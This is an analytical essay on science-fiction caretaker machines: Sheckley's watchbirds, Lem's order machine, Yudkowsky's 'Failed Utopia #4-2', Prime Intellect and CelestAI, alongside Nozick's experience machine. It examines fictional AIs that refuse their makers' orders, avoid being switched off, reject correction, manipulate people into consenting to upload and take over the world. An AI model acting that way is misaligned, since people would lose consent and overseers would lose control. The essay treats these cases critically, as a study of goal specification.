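One of the manufacturers, Gelsen, objects that machines shouldn't make such decisions, although he had earlier testified that the watchbirds needed these circuits to be fully effective. The government's representative reminds him of the innocent people who would die without them, and Gelsen gives way.

The watchbirds' instructions define murder as an act of violence in which one living organism breaks, mangles, maltreats or otherwise stops the functions of another. The watchbirds first stop a panicking robber who is about to shoot a grocer. They then stop a hired killer who is so calm that he gives off none of the usual signs, and they kill him when he keeps trying to aim. Violent crime falls by half, then by half again.

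Then a watchbird knocks out a man working in a slaughterhouse. Others halt an execution and protect a horse from a farmer's whip, a deer from a hunter and fish from a man whose family is starving. An old man tries to swat a fly, and a watchbird's shock stops his heart.

So far the watchbirds have mostly applied the definition as written. A cow is a living organism, and the definition has no exception for killing for food or killing under the law. Gelsen's chief engineer, Macintyre, admits that everybody assumed the watchbirds would think like people.

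But nobody had told the watchbirds what a living organism was, and here they do extend the rule. When the factories begin switching watchbirds off, the rest apparently conclude that they are alive, since switching them off stops their functions, and they no longer come back for repairs. A car is made of metal and runs, as they do, so they stop a tired driver from turning off his engine. They force a surgeon away from the operating table, and the patient dies. They then decide that the Earth and its crops are alive, which rules out ploughing and harvesting.

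The watchbirds' broader definition of murder also inflates their statistics. Suppose they have cut a town's murders from 100 a year to 25, but now also count 10,000 harvests, operations and fishing trips as murders. Their total has risen from 100 to 10,025. They take a rise like this as proof that mild shocks have failed, and start shocking to kill.

The watchbirds ignore the famine that follows because they prevent only acts, and starvation is an omission. A duty not to allow harm through inaction, like the one in Asimov's First Law, would have made them respond to it. But that duty also leads Asimov's Machines to run the economy.

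Macintyre hopes to design a circuit that would restrict the watchbirds, but by then they won't come in to have it fitted. Gelsen suggests letting them wear out, which would take up to a year. People are already going hungry, so the government won't wait. It orders the manufacturers to build Hawks, faster, armoured machines that hunt watchbirds. To save time, the manufacturers give the Hawks learning circuits and no restrictions. Gelsen asks what the Hawks will hunt when the watchbirds are gone, and Macintyre has no answer. In the last lines, a Hawk discovers other kinds of living organisms to kill.

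### Which premise carries the weight

Three assumptions could justify what these machines do: that harms to different people can be added together, that their forecasts are reliable, and that preventing harm justifies force.

The watchbirds go wrong without weighing one life against others. They protect every fly and potato separately, and would do much less damage if they weighed a fish against a hungry family. Their short-range forecasts are usually right, since the fisherman really was about to kill a fish. They rely on force, but most readers will be glad when they knock down the robber, because he is seconds away from shooting a man and everyone agrees that this would be murder. The same force becomes monstrous when their definition of murder is wrong and nobody can correct it.

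Asimov's Machines use hardly any force, and justifying their actions doesn't depend much on adding up harms. Being demoted is better than starving, so someone who compared only Vrasayana's loss with one famine victim's could still side with the Machines. Justifying Colossus's actions does require adding up harms, because it kills some people to keep others alive, and each death is as bad as the next.

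All the machines that govern humanity need good forecasts, and forecasting is the weakest part of their case for ruling. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* describes a calculation Colossus might make. War has killed somewhere between 150 million and a billion people in history, so a machine comparing death tolls would accept a million deaths to end it. But the essay points out that the real world got through the Cold War without a Colossus. The useful comparison is therefore between life under Colossus and what people would have managed by themselves, which may not have involved a war.

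Suppose Colossus kills 10,000 people to take control, and a nuclear war would kill 10 million. Adding up the deaths, the killing is worthwhile if

(*p* − *q*) × 10,000,000 > 10,000,

where *p* is the chance of war if people stay in charge and *q* is the chance if Colossus takes over. Colossus has to lower the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, which sounds easy. But if it overestimates its own effect by one percentage point, it will expect to save 100,000 people who were never going to die, and it will kill 10,000 for nothing. Nobody could show it the mistake afterwards, because a war that Colossus prevented looks exactly like a war that was never coming.

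The less harm a machine does, the less accurate its forecasts need to be. If the Machines are wrong about Vrasayana, someone can still give him a better job, whereas the destruction of the Russian town can't be undone.

The Sci-fi Interfaces essay defends Colossus largely by presuming that it has superhuman foresight. It compares humanity to a toddler whom an adult pulls away from a busy road. In that case, though, any passer-by can see the cars too. The essay concludes that a humane machine would explain what it foresees and how it knows, which Colossus never properly does.

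### Susan Calvin's case for the Machines

Of these machines, Asimov's probably have the best claim to trust. When Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future, Calvin answers that it never had one. People's lives always depended on economic forces that nobody understood, the weather and the fortunes of war. Now, she says, the machines understand those forces and are using them for humanity's good. Byerley finds this horrible, and Calvin replies, "Perhaps how wonderful!"

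Much of the rest of the story supports her. The Machines have ended famine and war. Vrasayana works as an engineer in the plant that replaced his, and nobody died in the canal cave-in. Byerley's plan to ban a political society and impose oaths would have hurt more people than the Machines have. Life hasn't become empty either, as it did for Underhill. The official who governs the Tropics is busy clearing jungle and watering deserts, and can't see why anyone thinks people are running out of initiative. His colleague in the East, though, cheerfully describes his job as a sinecure.

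Asimov may well have agreed with Calvin. Googe (2017) finds that even after the Second World War, Asimov still believed technology could help humanity and prevent conflict.

Byerley's best objection is that Calvin doesn't know any of this. She admits that she is guessing from a lifetime's experience with robots. Her theory explains why the Machine failed to warn Vrasayana and why Villafranca swore that its answer had changed, but it is very hard to disprove. She takes any mistake the Machines make as deliberate. If they won't explain it, she takes that as kindness, because the truth might hurt people's pride, although a faulty Machine could be just as silent.

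Her claim that humanity never had a say is also too hasty. People couldn't control the weather, but they could study it and store grain. The Machines, unlike the weather, change their plans to get round such efforts. If someone works out how to resist them, the Machines use that as data for their next decision.

Calvin suggests that people might be happiest in a farming society with a smaller population, or under a rigid caste system, and that the Machines would take them there, preferably without telling them. She thinks only the Machines know which is best, because they have far more data. But data about caste systems can't settle how much equality is worth, and neither can the First Law, which mentions only harm.

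Byerley could reasonably accept everything the Machines have done so far and still be horrified. If they did choose a caste system, he would probably first learn of it from another report of small mistakes.

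## Machines told to make people happy or orderly

Asimov's Machines have orders to prevent harm, and Sheckley's watchbirds have orders to prevent murder. In other stories the machine must produce something, usually happiness or order. Changing people may then be quicker than improving their circumstances, as it is for a hospital carer who drugs an unhappy patient.

### Perfect order on the planet of the Phools

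The Polish writer Stanisław Lem took this to a comic extreme in the "Twenty-Fourth Voyage" of his space traveller Ijon Tichy. Telltale Books' *The Twenty-Fourth Journey of Ion Tichy* dates the story to 1954. Tichy lands on a planet of empty cities, where thousands of shiny discs lie in geometric patterns across the countryside. The inhabitants are called the Phools in English, and their ruling council is the Plenum Moronicum, according to Blackwell's synopsis. One of the last survivors tells Tichy what happened.

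In *Diarios de las estrellas* (Lem, 1971), the Spanish edition of Tichy's adventures, the disaster begins with unemployment. New machines do all the factory work, so the workers have no wages and starve beside piles of goods they can't afford. When Tichy asks why the Phools didn't share the factories, the survivor is horrified. He says their highest law is that nobody may be forced or even encouraged to do anything, and the owners wanted to keep their factories.

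When the workers threaten to revolt, the council gives the inventor of the new machines six months to build one that can govern. The machine's directive is to establish "Perfect and Absolute Order". It may offer people choices but may not command or forbid anything. One factory owner adds that its work should please even the most refined taste.

The machine first sends out small robots to buy up the unsold goods. The robots dress in brocade, grease their axles with face cream and weep synthetic tears over sad passages in books. The owners are delighted, but the workers are no better off. Then the machine builds a glittering palace and invites everyone to come in if they wish. Robots hand out food and drink to the crowds outside. Over fifteen days millions of Phools go in, and the machine turns them all into discs.

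When the council protests, the machine tells its members to look at themselves. Some are tall and some are short, and their limbs stick out everywhere. They stop to look at flowers and clouds and wander in the woods for no reason, and the machine can find no mathematical harmony in any of this. The discs are solid and symmetrical, and it guarantees they will last for centuries.

The flowers and clouds show what the council left out of the directive. The council used "order" to mean that hungry people should stop threatening the rich, and nobody thought to add that they should remain people. Bostrom calls this *perverse instantiation*, meeting the wording of a goal in a way its authors would reject. The inventor didn't foresee it either. He was one of the first to enter the palace, and when the council summons him, his son rolls him in as a disc.

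The machine says it has respected everyone's freedom, since nobody had to enter the palace. But it never told the visitors what it would do to them, and many were starving when its robots offered them a meal. The council accepts this defence anyway, partly because most of the missing are workers. The machine then announces that anyone who wants a neighbour turned into a disc need only tell the robots. Each of the remaining Phools fears that somebody else will act first, and in one night they denounce their parents, grandchildren and brothers until only a handful are left.

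This last offer breaks the rule against force, because the robots take away people who never agreed to go. The survivor still insists that the machine has respected freedom. When the palace doors open again, he breaks off mid-word and runs inside.

SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław* finds the conventions of socialist realism in Lem's first novels and a "black grotesque" in the Tichy stories. This story has some of both. Lem mainly attacks a kind of freedom that left the workers free to starve long before the machine existed. The machine adopts the council's idea of freedom and applies it to everybody, including the council.

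### Happiness becomes the law

A machine told to make people happy has to keep some of them alive, but one told only to create order could kill everyone. In *The Joy Makers* (1961), the American writer James Gunn follows a society that aims above all to make people happy. Science Fiction Ruminations (2012) describes the novel, which Gunn built from three magazine stories of 1955, as largely a satire, with the first part aimed at some aspects of Scientology.

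In that first part, a businessman tries to ruin a new company that sells happiness, and fails. By the second part, set in 2035, hedonism has been the law for three decades. A constitutional amendment made it law in 2004, according to Fantasy Literature's *The Joy Makers by James Gunn*. The hero, whom Gunn mostly calls the Hedonist, is a mixture of psychiatrist, life coach, sex trainer and mentor to hundreds of young people.

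Hedonists work mainly on people's minds. Worlds Without End's page on *The Joy Makers* describes training that starts before school, and lobotomy for those who never learn to be happy. Williamson's humanoids operate on dissenters for the same reason, but in the second part of Gunn's novel humans are still in charge.

The Hedonist sincerely believes in the system, but he discovers that his colleagues have given in to power and fantasy. Kirkus Reviews says they have substituted "pleasure" for "happiness". This makes a machine much more useful to them, because it can supply pleasure directly to someone who does nothing. The Hedonist escapes with his girlfriend to help settle Venus.

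Centuries later, mechanical duplicates of people attack the sane society built there on his teaching. An investigator, D'Glas M'Gregor, travels to Earth and finds that everyone has retreated into artificial wombs that feed them fantasies, while a huge computer runs the planet. He destroys it by telling it that it has to be happy too.

His trick works because the directive covers what people feel but not who will look after them. If everyone lies dreaming, somebody or something must stay awake to keep the wombs running. The computer can do this only as long as nobody counts it among those who must be happy.

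### A hundred and seven precautions

The inventor in "Failed Utopia #4-2" expects a machine to take shortcuts like these and tries to forbid them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and theorist of AI risk, published this short story in January 2009. The inventor wants people to be happy and thinks that wish contains every other. He spends years teaching an AI about happiness and gives it 107 precautions, including that it must not want to lie to people, arrange their lives for them or tamper with their minds. These three would rule out Gunn's wombs and lobotomies.

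The AI then improves itself for about three hours, until it is powerful enough to act. A man named Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell on Mars. His body is young again, and a fingertip he lost years ago has grown back. The most beautiful woman he has ever seen is beside him, crying, and she tells him she was born five minutes ago.

The AI appears as a withered old figure and says that men and women can make each other only somewhat happy, because neither is close enough to what the other wants. It could fix this by altering their minds, but its precautions rule that out. It has therefore sent all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and created ideal partners for both. Stephen will not see his wife Helen or his daughter Lisa for a long time. The AI expects people to be considerably happier in about a week.

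A made-up example shows why the long list of precautions didn't help. Suppose altering people's minds would produce 100 units of happiness, deceiving them 90, separating the sexes 80, and curing their diseases but otherwise leaving them alone 60. The inventor wants the last plan but forbids only the first two, so the AI separates the sexes, because that plan has the highest remaining score.

Let *H*(*x*) be the happiness that plan *x* produces. The AI picks the permitted plan with the highest *H*(*x*). If the inventor wants plan *w*, he must forbid every plan for which *H*(*x*) > *H*(*w*), including plans that nobody has thought of yet. A more intelligent machine will find more of these plans, so a list of forbidden plans that was long enough for the young AI may be too short for the adult one.

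Stephen says he doesn't want any of this. The AI replies that it understands him completely. It even knows how people would have wanted the inventor to program it, but he didn't program it to care about that. The precautions don't let anyone refuse, either. The inventor had realised that people can be mistaken about what will make them happy, and giving everyone a veto would have let them block some changes they would later be glad of.

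One precaution does work, a rule that the AI must shut down if 90% of humanity asks for its death. Stephen asks, the AI tells him that the figure has reached about 89.8%, and a moment later it vanishes, but its changes stay in place. Mars has no industry, and the men will need decades to develop the technology to reach the women. The inventor's rule counted only requests that people actually made, and they couldn't make them until they knew what the AI had done. The AI had claimed to know in advance every argument Stephen would make, so a rule that counted objections it could predict would have stopped it before it moved anyone.

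The optimizer chooses a plan that gets it switched off within minutes, probably because the shutdown condition is a plain rule that it has no goal of triggering or avoiding. It also loses little by its own measure, since the partners and the healthy bodies will go on making people happy without it.

The AI knows that Stephen would never willingly break his promises to Helen, so it breaks up the marriage without asking him. The directive gave those promises no value of their own. The plan also treats men and women as if they mattered to each other only as lovers. The story doesn't mention sisters, colleagues or friends, or what happens to gay people. A reader could blame either the AI or Yudkowsky for these gaps.

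Stephen ends the story on his knees, whispering Helen's name and vomiting on the new grass. His disgust is some evidence that the plan is bad, but perhaps not much. Yudkowsky argues in *Eutopia is Scary* that even a successful future would shock people who arrived in it without time to adapt. He points out that people in the sixteenth century burned cats for entertainment, and a visitor from that time might well find the modern distaste for it strange. The loss of Helen and Lisa is a better reason to object, because it would still be a loss after Stephen got used to living on Mars.

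### An app for chicken wings

In the television series *Mrs. Davis* (2023), the world becomes satisfied more or less by accident. Almost everyone takes advice from an algorithm that sends its users on quests and speaks to them through an earpiece. Den of Geek's *Mrs. Davis Ending Explained* lists its names in different countries, including Mrs. Davis, Mum, Madonna and Mamá. According to The Cinemaholic's *Who Made Mrs Davis?*, it has given people a purpose and ended war and poverty. The heroine, a nun called Simone, distrusts it. She agrees to look for the Holy Grail on its behalf if it will shut down in return.

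In the last episode, Simone finds Joy, the programmer who wrote the original code in 2013 as an app for Buffalo Wild Wings, an American restaurant chain. The company rejected the idea as far too ambitious, and Joy put the code online for anyone to use. Digital Trends notes that she removed every mention of the restaurant but left much of the design as it was.

The algorithm was told to satisfy customers, and its strangest habits turn out to be features of the app. Its most devoted users try to earn a pair of wings, which were originally chicken wings. Some get theirs by accepting an "expiration date", the day they will die. Joy had meant the date for coupons, but the algorithm applied it to customers. Simone's friend Wiley has accepted this bargain, and Looper's *Mrs. Davis Finale* describes how he prepares to die on a lethal rollercoaster.

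The quest for the Grail comes from the company's manual, which begins, "100% customer satisfaction is our Holy Grail." According to Inverse, Joy explains that the algorithm realised it could never satisfy every customer and tried to get round this by removing the Grail. A human employee would have recognised the figure of speech and known that the chain wanted satisfied customers to come back and buy more wings. A target of 99% would have been fine for that.

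The algorithm keeps its side of the bargain, which makes it far easier to get rid of than Williamson's Central. The Cinemaholic's *Mrs Davis Season 1 Finale Recap* describes Simone considering what she has seen, including the ways the algorithm brings people together, and deciding to have it shut down. But she decides for everyone who uses it. Most of them seem happy with it, so she is overriding their choice, presumably for their own good.

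### Nozick's experience machine

Simone's decision is easier to defend if a contented life can still be a bad one. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that it can. He imagined a machine that stimulates a person's brain to produce any experience they like. They might believe that they are making a friend or writing a great novel while they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their head. They choose their experiences in advance and come out every two years to choose the next set.

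Nozick asked his readers whether they would plug in, and expected most of them to refuse. He removed an obvious reason to refuse by saying that everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would have to stay outside to look after family or friends. He also told readers to ignore the problem of who would service the machines, the same problem M'Gregor uses to destroy the computer on Gunn's Earth.

The argument is aimed at *hedonism*, here meaning the theory that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life good for the person living it. It goes roughly like this:

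1. If hedonism is true, then of two lives, the one that feels better is better for the person who lives it.
2. Life in the machine would feel better than life outside.
3. So if hedonism is true, life in the machine would be better for the person.
4. But life in the machine would not be better for the person.
5. So hedonism is false, and something other than how a life feels can make it better or worse.

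The second premise is true by stipulation, since Nozick can make the machine as pleasant as he likes. The fourth needs an argument, and the main one is that people who think about the machine don't want to plug in. Nozick suggested three reasons for this. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality that people didn't make.

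Nozick's reasons apply to the dreamers in Gunn's wombs, who do nothing and meet nobody. They hardly apply to the Phools, because a disc presumably doesn't feel anything. They also don't explain what is wrong on Yudkowsky's Mars, where Stephen is free to do whatever he likes and the woman beside him is a real person with feelings of her own, but the AI has taken away his wife.

Hedonists usually reply by rejecting the fourth premise. They accept that people would refuse to plug in, but say this only shows what people want, and people often want things that are bad for them. They can also explain the refusal by saying that some readers can't help imagining that the machine will break down, while others are horrified by the thought of the tank, although the horror would stop once they were in it.

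Another explanation is that caring about the truth usually benefits people. Someone who wants real friends, and takes the trouble to find out who they are, will probably end up with more reliable friends and a happier life than someone who settles for flattery. After years of this, people value real friendship for its own sake. When Nozick's machine offers them the pleasure of friendship without real friends, they still prefer real friendship out of habit.

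This is a reasonable account of why people might be wrong about the machine, but hedonism has other consequences that are hard to accept. Two women could have lives that feel exactly the same throughout, even though the first has friends who love her and the second has friends who despise her but hide it so well that she never suspects. A hedonist has to say they are equally well off. Most of the hedonist's explanations don't apply here, because the example has no tank, no machine that might break down and no new life to get used to. The only one left is habit, and it isn't obvious that habit is why anyone would rather be the first woman.

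### Preferring what one already has

Another reply to Nozick is that people refuse to plug in because they prefer the life they already have, whatever it is. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in a study published in 2010 by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been inside an experience machine all along, by mistake, and could either stay or leave for their real lives. 46% chose to stay when told nothing about those lives, compared with 87% when told that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison.

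If the students had cared about reality above everything else, nearly all of them should have left, even for a prison cell. Some of the resistance to Nozick's machine must therefore come from attachment to a familiar life, but not all of it. More than half of the students who knew nothing about their real lives would have given up everything familiar for something unknown, apparently just because it was real. De Brigard's groups were small and the students only imagined the choice, so the exact percentages don't matter much.

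Preferring what one already has isn't always a bias. The AI offers Stephen a partner who would probably make him happier than Helen did, and he refuses because he loves Helen. Part of loving somebody is being unwilling to exchange them for a better match. If this is a mistake, parents also make it when they prefer their own child to a cleverer one.

The same attachment could later count in the AI's favour. After ten years on Mars, Stephen may love the woman from the cell and sincerely refuse to go back to Helen. It would then be hard to insist that his life was bad for him, but the AI would still have wronged him. If a couple steals a baby and raises her lovingly, she may be happy at twenty and want to stay with them, but it was still wrong to steal her. Anyone who objects to a caretaker machine can therefore admit that the people in its care are living well, and object to how they came to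 live that way.

People's approval is even weaker evidence when a machine has altered their minds, as the humanoids altered Forester's. It would be stronger evidence if they still approved after learning how the machine made them content and getting a real chance to leave. Users of Nozick's machine get something like this every two years, when they come out of the tank. Gunn's dreamers never do. Stephen knows what the AI did to him, but he will have no way to leave for decades.

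The users of Mrs. Davis are in a better position than the people in the other stories. They can take out the earpiece, as Simone did, and most choose to keep it in. But they don't know that Mrs. Davis's idea of satisfaction comes from a restaurant manual, and Wiley might have reconsidered his expiration date if he had known that it began as a coupon. Simone could have told everyone what Joy told her and let them decide.

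## Machines that satisfy every wish: Prime Intellect and CelestAI

A machine that gives people whatever they ask for ought to be safer than one with its own theory of happiness, because it would have no reason to take away a boy's football or move anyone's wife to another planet. Two stories that their writers put online for free describe machines roughly like this. In Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (2002), a computer grants almost any wish except the wish to die. In the novella *Friendship is Optimal* (2012), by the pseudonymous Iceman, a computer wants to *upload* everyone, or move their minds into a computer, but it must get their permission first.

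### The patient in room 108

Lawrence, the inventor in Williams's novel, builds thinking computers that obey Asimov's Three Laws. He keeps the code secret so that the army can't remove the laws and use his machines to guide missiles. A company called ChipTec pays for his largest computer, Prime Intellect, and supplies chips that signal to each other faster than light.

Prime Intellect's first independent act is mildly paternalistic. After a man fires a rifle at Lawrence in a television studio, the computer refuses to appear on stage with Lawrence again. When Lawrence says he will order it to, it answers that it cannot comply, because protecting his life takes priority over obeying him. Lawrence is annoyed but mostly proud.

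ChipTec then threatens to dismantle Prime Intellect unless it proves useful. The computer studies the physics of its own chips and discovers how to move matter at will. It makes a briefcase float, then teleports a visiting military adviser back to his colleagues without asking him. Lawrence opens the program that lets him edit its rules and tries to add three more:

1. It may not change a person's position, body or any other characteristic without permission.
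2. It may not interpret the contents of a person's mind to understand or predict what they will do.
3. It may not use any technology to manipulate a person's surroundings without permission.

Prime Intellect accepts the first two and rejects the third, because the third conflicts with something it is already doing under the First Law. Lawrence remembers that there is a hospital less than two kilometres away.

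In room 108 of that hospital, Caroline Hubert, who is 106 and full of tumours, is dying of a morphine overdose. Her regular nurse has been stealing her painkillers for years, so her chart wrongly shows a high tolerance, and another nurse has based a dose on it. Prime Intellect squeezes Caroline's heart until it can get the heart beating again, and removes the morphine from her body molecule by molecule. It doesn't notice that this brings back her pain. Then it removes the cancer.

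Nobody has asked Caroline, though the first of the new rules seems to require it. But Lawrence could rank a breach of that rule only second in severity, below causing a death, which is presumably why the rule doesn't stop the rescue, and few readers would want it to. Caroline is still frail, and Prime Intellect can't watch over her and study medicine at the same time, so it copies its circuits into blocks of silicon and becomes much more powerful. Lawrence could still try the circuit breakers in the basement, but he loves what he has made and can't bring himself to do it.

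### Death as a hobby

Prime Intellect goes on to abolish death, illness and scarcity. It moves everyone into a world it controls completely, where they can have whatever they ask for. TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki about storytelling, opens its page on *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* with a description of this future that lists the evils it lacks, from war to shame, and ends "and nothing to do".

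Centuries later Caroline is young, healthy and furious. She is the most famous of the Death Jockeys, people who compete to die in the most inventive and painful ways. Before each death, Prime Intellect agrees by contract not to step in, however much they beg. It lets them die and immediately brings them back.

Williamson's humanoids had to forbid even slightly dangerous things because they couldn't undo a death. Prime Intellect can undo one, so it can allow far more while guarding people just as strictly. Sledge wanted people to be free to risk their lives and take the consequences, but Prime Intellect lets them take the risks and then removes the consequences. For Caroline, this makes the risk worthless. She keeps looking for a more extreme death, but none of them can be permanent.

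She does better when something is difficult. In a late chapter, Williams has her take stock of a ship and plan how to build a craft that could carry her away from it. The work will probably take years. She has plenty of time, but she plans as carefully as a person with only one life might.

Caroline eventually finds Lawrence, and they force Prime Intellect into a conflict between its laws that it can't resolve. It undoes its changes to the world, and they wake up apparently alone on a wild Earth. Caroline has reason to prefer this, since she was ready to die when Prime Intellect saved her. But she has also ended the lives of everyone who liked living under Prime Intellect, and Williams gives little space to their views.

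In a later essay, *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams blames the programmer, Lawrence, for getting the machine's goals wrong, though with some sympathy. The novel's great change effectively happens in 1988, so Lawrence doesn't know about later work on goal systems that might have prevented what Williams calls the "Second Law lock-out". Once a machine can prevent every death, the First Law overrides almost any order to stand back.

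### A contract for a game about ponies

Hanna, the inventor in Iceman's story, is more worried about AI than Lawrence was. She runs a games company called Hofvarpnir Studios and is one of the world's leading experts on AI. According to TV Tropes' page on *Friendship is Optimal*, Loki, an AI she made for an earlier game, showed signs of wanting to take over the world, and the company had to shut it down. Other people are working on their own AIs, and she doubts they will be careful.

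The toy company Hasbro wants an online game based on its cartoon *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*, and Hofvarpnir wins the contract. Hanna builds an AI to run the game and models it on Princess Celestia, who rules the land of Equestria in the cartoon. Fans call it CelestAI. Its directive is to "satisfy values through friendship and ponies".

The first half of that directive is much better than an order to make people happy. Someone who values solving hard problems doesn't want a drug that imitates the feeling, so CelestAI has to supply hard problems. One player, David, becomes a unicorn and has to learn magic from the beginning, almost certainly because he likes learning. Players who want to fight monsters can do so. The second half is there because Hasbro was paying for a pony game, and nobody at the company thought the contract would decide humanity's future.

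At first people play on a tablet called a PonyPad. CelestAI controls every other character, gives out badges for almost everything and watches how each player reacts. Then it invents a way to upload people permanently. The process destroys the human body, and the person wakes in Equestria as a pony. CelestAI can satisfy people's values far better once it controls everything around them and can read their minds directly, so it wants everybody to upload.

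Hanna's consent rule bars CelestAI from uploading people or altering their minds unless they agree in speech or writing, and from coercing them. But the rule doesn't require people to be sober or to understand what they are agreeing to. CelestAI's definition of coercion is also narrow, which leaves it free to arrange events so that people want to agree.

### How CelestAI gets a yes

Many of the first people to upload are terminally ill, and for them the offer is easy to defend. A girl called Rachel, whose mother abuses her, runs away to one of the upload centres and becomes a pegasus. David is lonely and has no luck with women. CelestAI tells him that attractive women at college only chase a minority of "bad boys". This may or may not be true, but it persuades him. CelestAI has also introduced him to a shy pony called Butterscotch, and gives her a mind of her own once he uploads.

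Lars, who works on the business side of Hofvarpnir, is harder to persuade. He thinks the ponies are girlish and backs uploading only because it will make money. CelestAI gets him to visit a centre and serves him a virtual beer. One makes him drunk, and TV Tropes suggests that CelestAI may also have put alcohol into his blood. He then agrees aloud to be uploaded, and CelestAI accepts this as consent.

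Lars becomes a pony called Hoppy Times and hates it for a month. Then he learns that CelestAI could have changed his mind so that he enjoyed being a pony, if he had asked. He asks, and it makes the change. He complains that it should have set things up so that he would want this. CelestAI stares at him until he realises that it had.

Most of the pressure on everyone else to upload comes from the people who have already done so. Those with necessary but miserable jobs have the most reason to leave, and when they do, life gets worse for those who remain. Even before Lars uploads, there is less and less to buy with the money he has made. CelestAI also tries to influence programmers who know enough to build a rival, and deletes copies of Hanna's research from the internet. It has some reason to do this. One depressed programmer accidentally made an AI that was about to release a plague to freeze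 everyone's face in something like a smile, and CelestAI stops it.

People who refuse to upload can still be useful to CelestAI. TV Tropes' *Friendship Is Optimal* page describes a spin-off, Defoloce's *Always Say No*, set after most people have left and civilisation has all but collapsed. In it, CelestAI recruits Greg, a former soldier who repeatedly refuses to upload, to reach people who are willing but need help.

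Eventually one man is left on Earth. He never agrees, so CelestAI obeys the rule and lets him die as a human being. Shortly afterwards it begins converting the planet and all its animals into computers.

CelestAI then spreads through the galaxy and beyond, looking for more material. Its directive covers only humans, and Hanna's definition of a human seems to depend on how the brain is organised. In a distant galaxy, CelestAI finds a six-limbed species that fits the definition and persuades them to upload. Other intelligent species don't fit, so it kills them and uses their planets, much as a paperclip maximizer would.

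### Síofra and the machine that knows her name

Iceman let other people write stories in the same world, and many did. *Ponyfeather Publishing Release* (2021) announced an anthology of fifteen of these stories, more than 700 pages long. The anthology left out most of the stories that fans considered essential, because they were novels. One of those was *Caelum Est Conterrens* (Latin for "heaven is terrifying"), by Chatoyance.

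Chatoyance shows the process more slowly, following one customer, a middle-aged woman named Síofra who loves the game, from her first PonyPad to her decision to upload. Readers who commented on the early chapters noticed how gently the story begins. The game pronounces Síofra's unusual name correctly without being told how, and later CelestAI tells her to go to bed. One reader found the pronunciation disturbing. Another couldn't see why, since players expect a good game to draw them in. A third said the story filled a gap in Iceman's by showing how an ordinary player comes to consider leaving for good.

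Síofra is sober when she decides, and she has time to think and ask questions, but she can't check the answers. Everything she knows about life in Equestria comes from CelestAI or from ponies it controls or has rebuilt. Iceman joined the discussion and accepted the criticism that CelestAI talks to every character in his own story in much the same way, agreeing that it would obviously adapt to each of them. Síofra therefore gets a Celestia whose manner was chosen for her, and she can't find out how it would have behaved with someone else.

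### Why the consent rule fails

A consent rule protects people well against a machine that doesn't care about the answer. CelestAI cares a great deal. Suppose it scores a woman's ordinary life at 20 and her life as a pony at 100. If she has a chance *p* of saying yes, the score it can expect is

20(1 − *p*) + 100*p* = 20 + 80*p*.

If she has a 10% chance of agreeing, the expected score is 28. If CelestAI's persuasion raises that chance to 90%, the expected score is 92. Making her ordinary life twice as good, as someone who respected her reluctance might, would raise the score only to 46 if the chance of her agreeing stayed at 10%. Under this rule, CelestAI therefore puts its effort into persuasion.

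It also gives CelestAI a reason to let her ordinary life get worse. Suppose the shops and hospitals near her close, which lowers her life from 20 to 5 and raises the chance that she agrees to 90%. The expected score is then 90.5, more than three times what it was when she was comfortable. Even if her life fell to zero, the expected score would still be higher than before as long as the chance of a yes rose above 28%. This is roughly what happens to the people who stay behind on Earth. CelestAI doesn't have to attack or even dislike them, because it expects their agreement to add far more to the score than their misery takes away.

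The rule does stop CelestAI from uploading everyone by force, which would otherwise score 100 each time. Because of it, the last man on Earth gets to die as he wanted to.

A yes should also be evidence that the change is good for the person. Imagine 200 people, half of whom would be better off in Equestria. If nobody pressed them, perhaps 60 of the 100 who would benefit would agree, along with 10 of the 100 who wouldn't benefit. About 86% of those who said yes would then be right. Now suppose CelestAI is so persuasive that 90 people in each group agree. Only half of those who say yes are then right, the same share as if people had been chosen at random.

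People also try to win each other's consent, as CelestAI might point out, but they have less control over the result. A surgeon who is sure that an operation will save a patient hopes he will agree and chooses her words with care, but she can't see into his brain and work out in advance which words will succeed. If she gets him drunk first, a court can decide that his consent wasn't valid, whereas in Iceman's story only CelestAI can decide that.

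Hanna could have written a stricter rule that banned alcohol and listed facts people must hear first. That would have protected Lars, who had been drinking, but not David, who was sober and lonely. The list would also have the same weakness as the 107 precautions in "Failed Utopia #4-2", because CelestAI would look for whatever the list left out.

She could also have changed the scoring so that CelestAI counted a refusal as 100, the same as a yes. The expected score would then be 100 whatever the chance of a yes, and CelestAI would gain nothing by persuading anyone. But it would also have no reason to offer uploading to a dying man or to answer his questions honestly.

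Lawrence's second rule looks more promising than either of these. It forbids Prime Intellect to interpret the contents of people's minds to predict what they will do, so it can't rehearse a conversation with a model of the person. It could still learn a lot by listening to them, as a good salesman does. The rule would make CelestAI less persuasive without changing its reasons for persuading people, but that would still be worthwhile because at least some people would say no and be left alone.

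### Utopia or horror story

Readers disagree about whether *Friendship is Optimal* ends well. *MLP*, a long essay on the cartoon and its fans, says they split evenly between those who see a utopia and those who see "a particularly horrifying dystopia". A typical reaction, it says, is that the story's world "would be hell, but it's better than our world today". The even split is one fan's impression, and nobody seems to have counted the readers on each side.

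The story is meant to be frightening. According to TV Tropes, Iceman wrote it partly to draw attention to AI safety research. TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal*, which collects readers' opinions, says that some readers needed to be told that it was cosmic horror and not wish-fulfilment. But the essay *varieties of doom* calls it "nominally a horror story" that mainly makes readers want to go to pony heaven, and *my favorite depiction of utopia*, a post for people who hope AI will bring about a wonderful future, lists it among "utopian (or utopia-adjacent) worlds".

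Readers who want to live in Equestria have good reasons. Nobody there falls ill or grows old, and dying means a little pain and a trip to the hospital. Rachel gets away from her mother. People remain recognisably themselves, with their memories and most of their tastes, and few of them are bored after hundreds of millions of years. Butterscotch has a mind of her own and David's friendship with her is real, so Equestria isn't quite Nozick's experience machine. CelestAI even lets people die permanently if they ask and it is convinced that this is what they value, so it could have given Caroline the death that Prime Intellect refused her.

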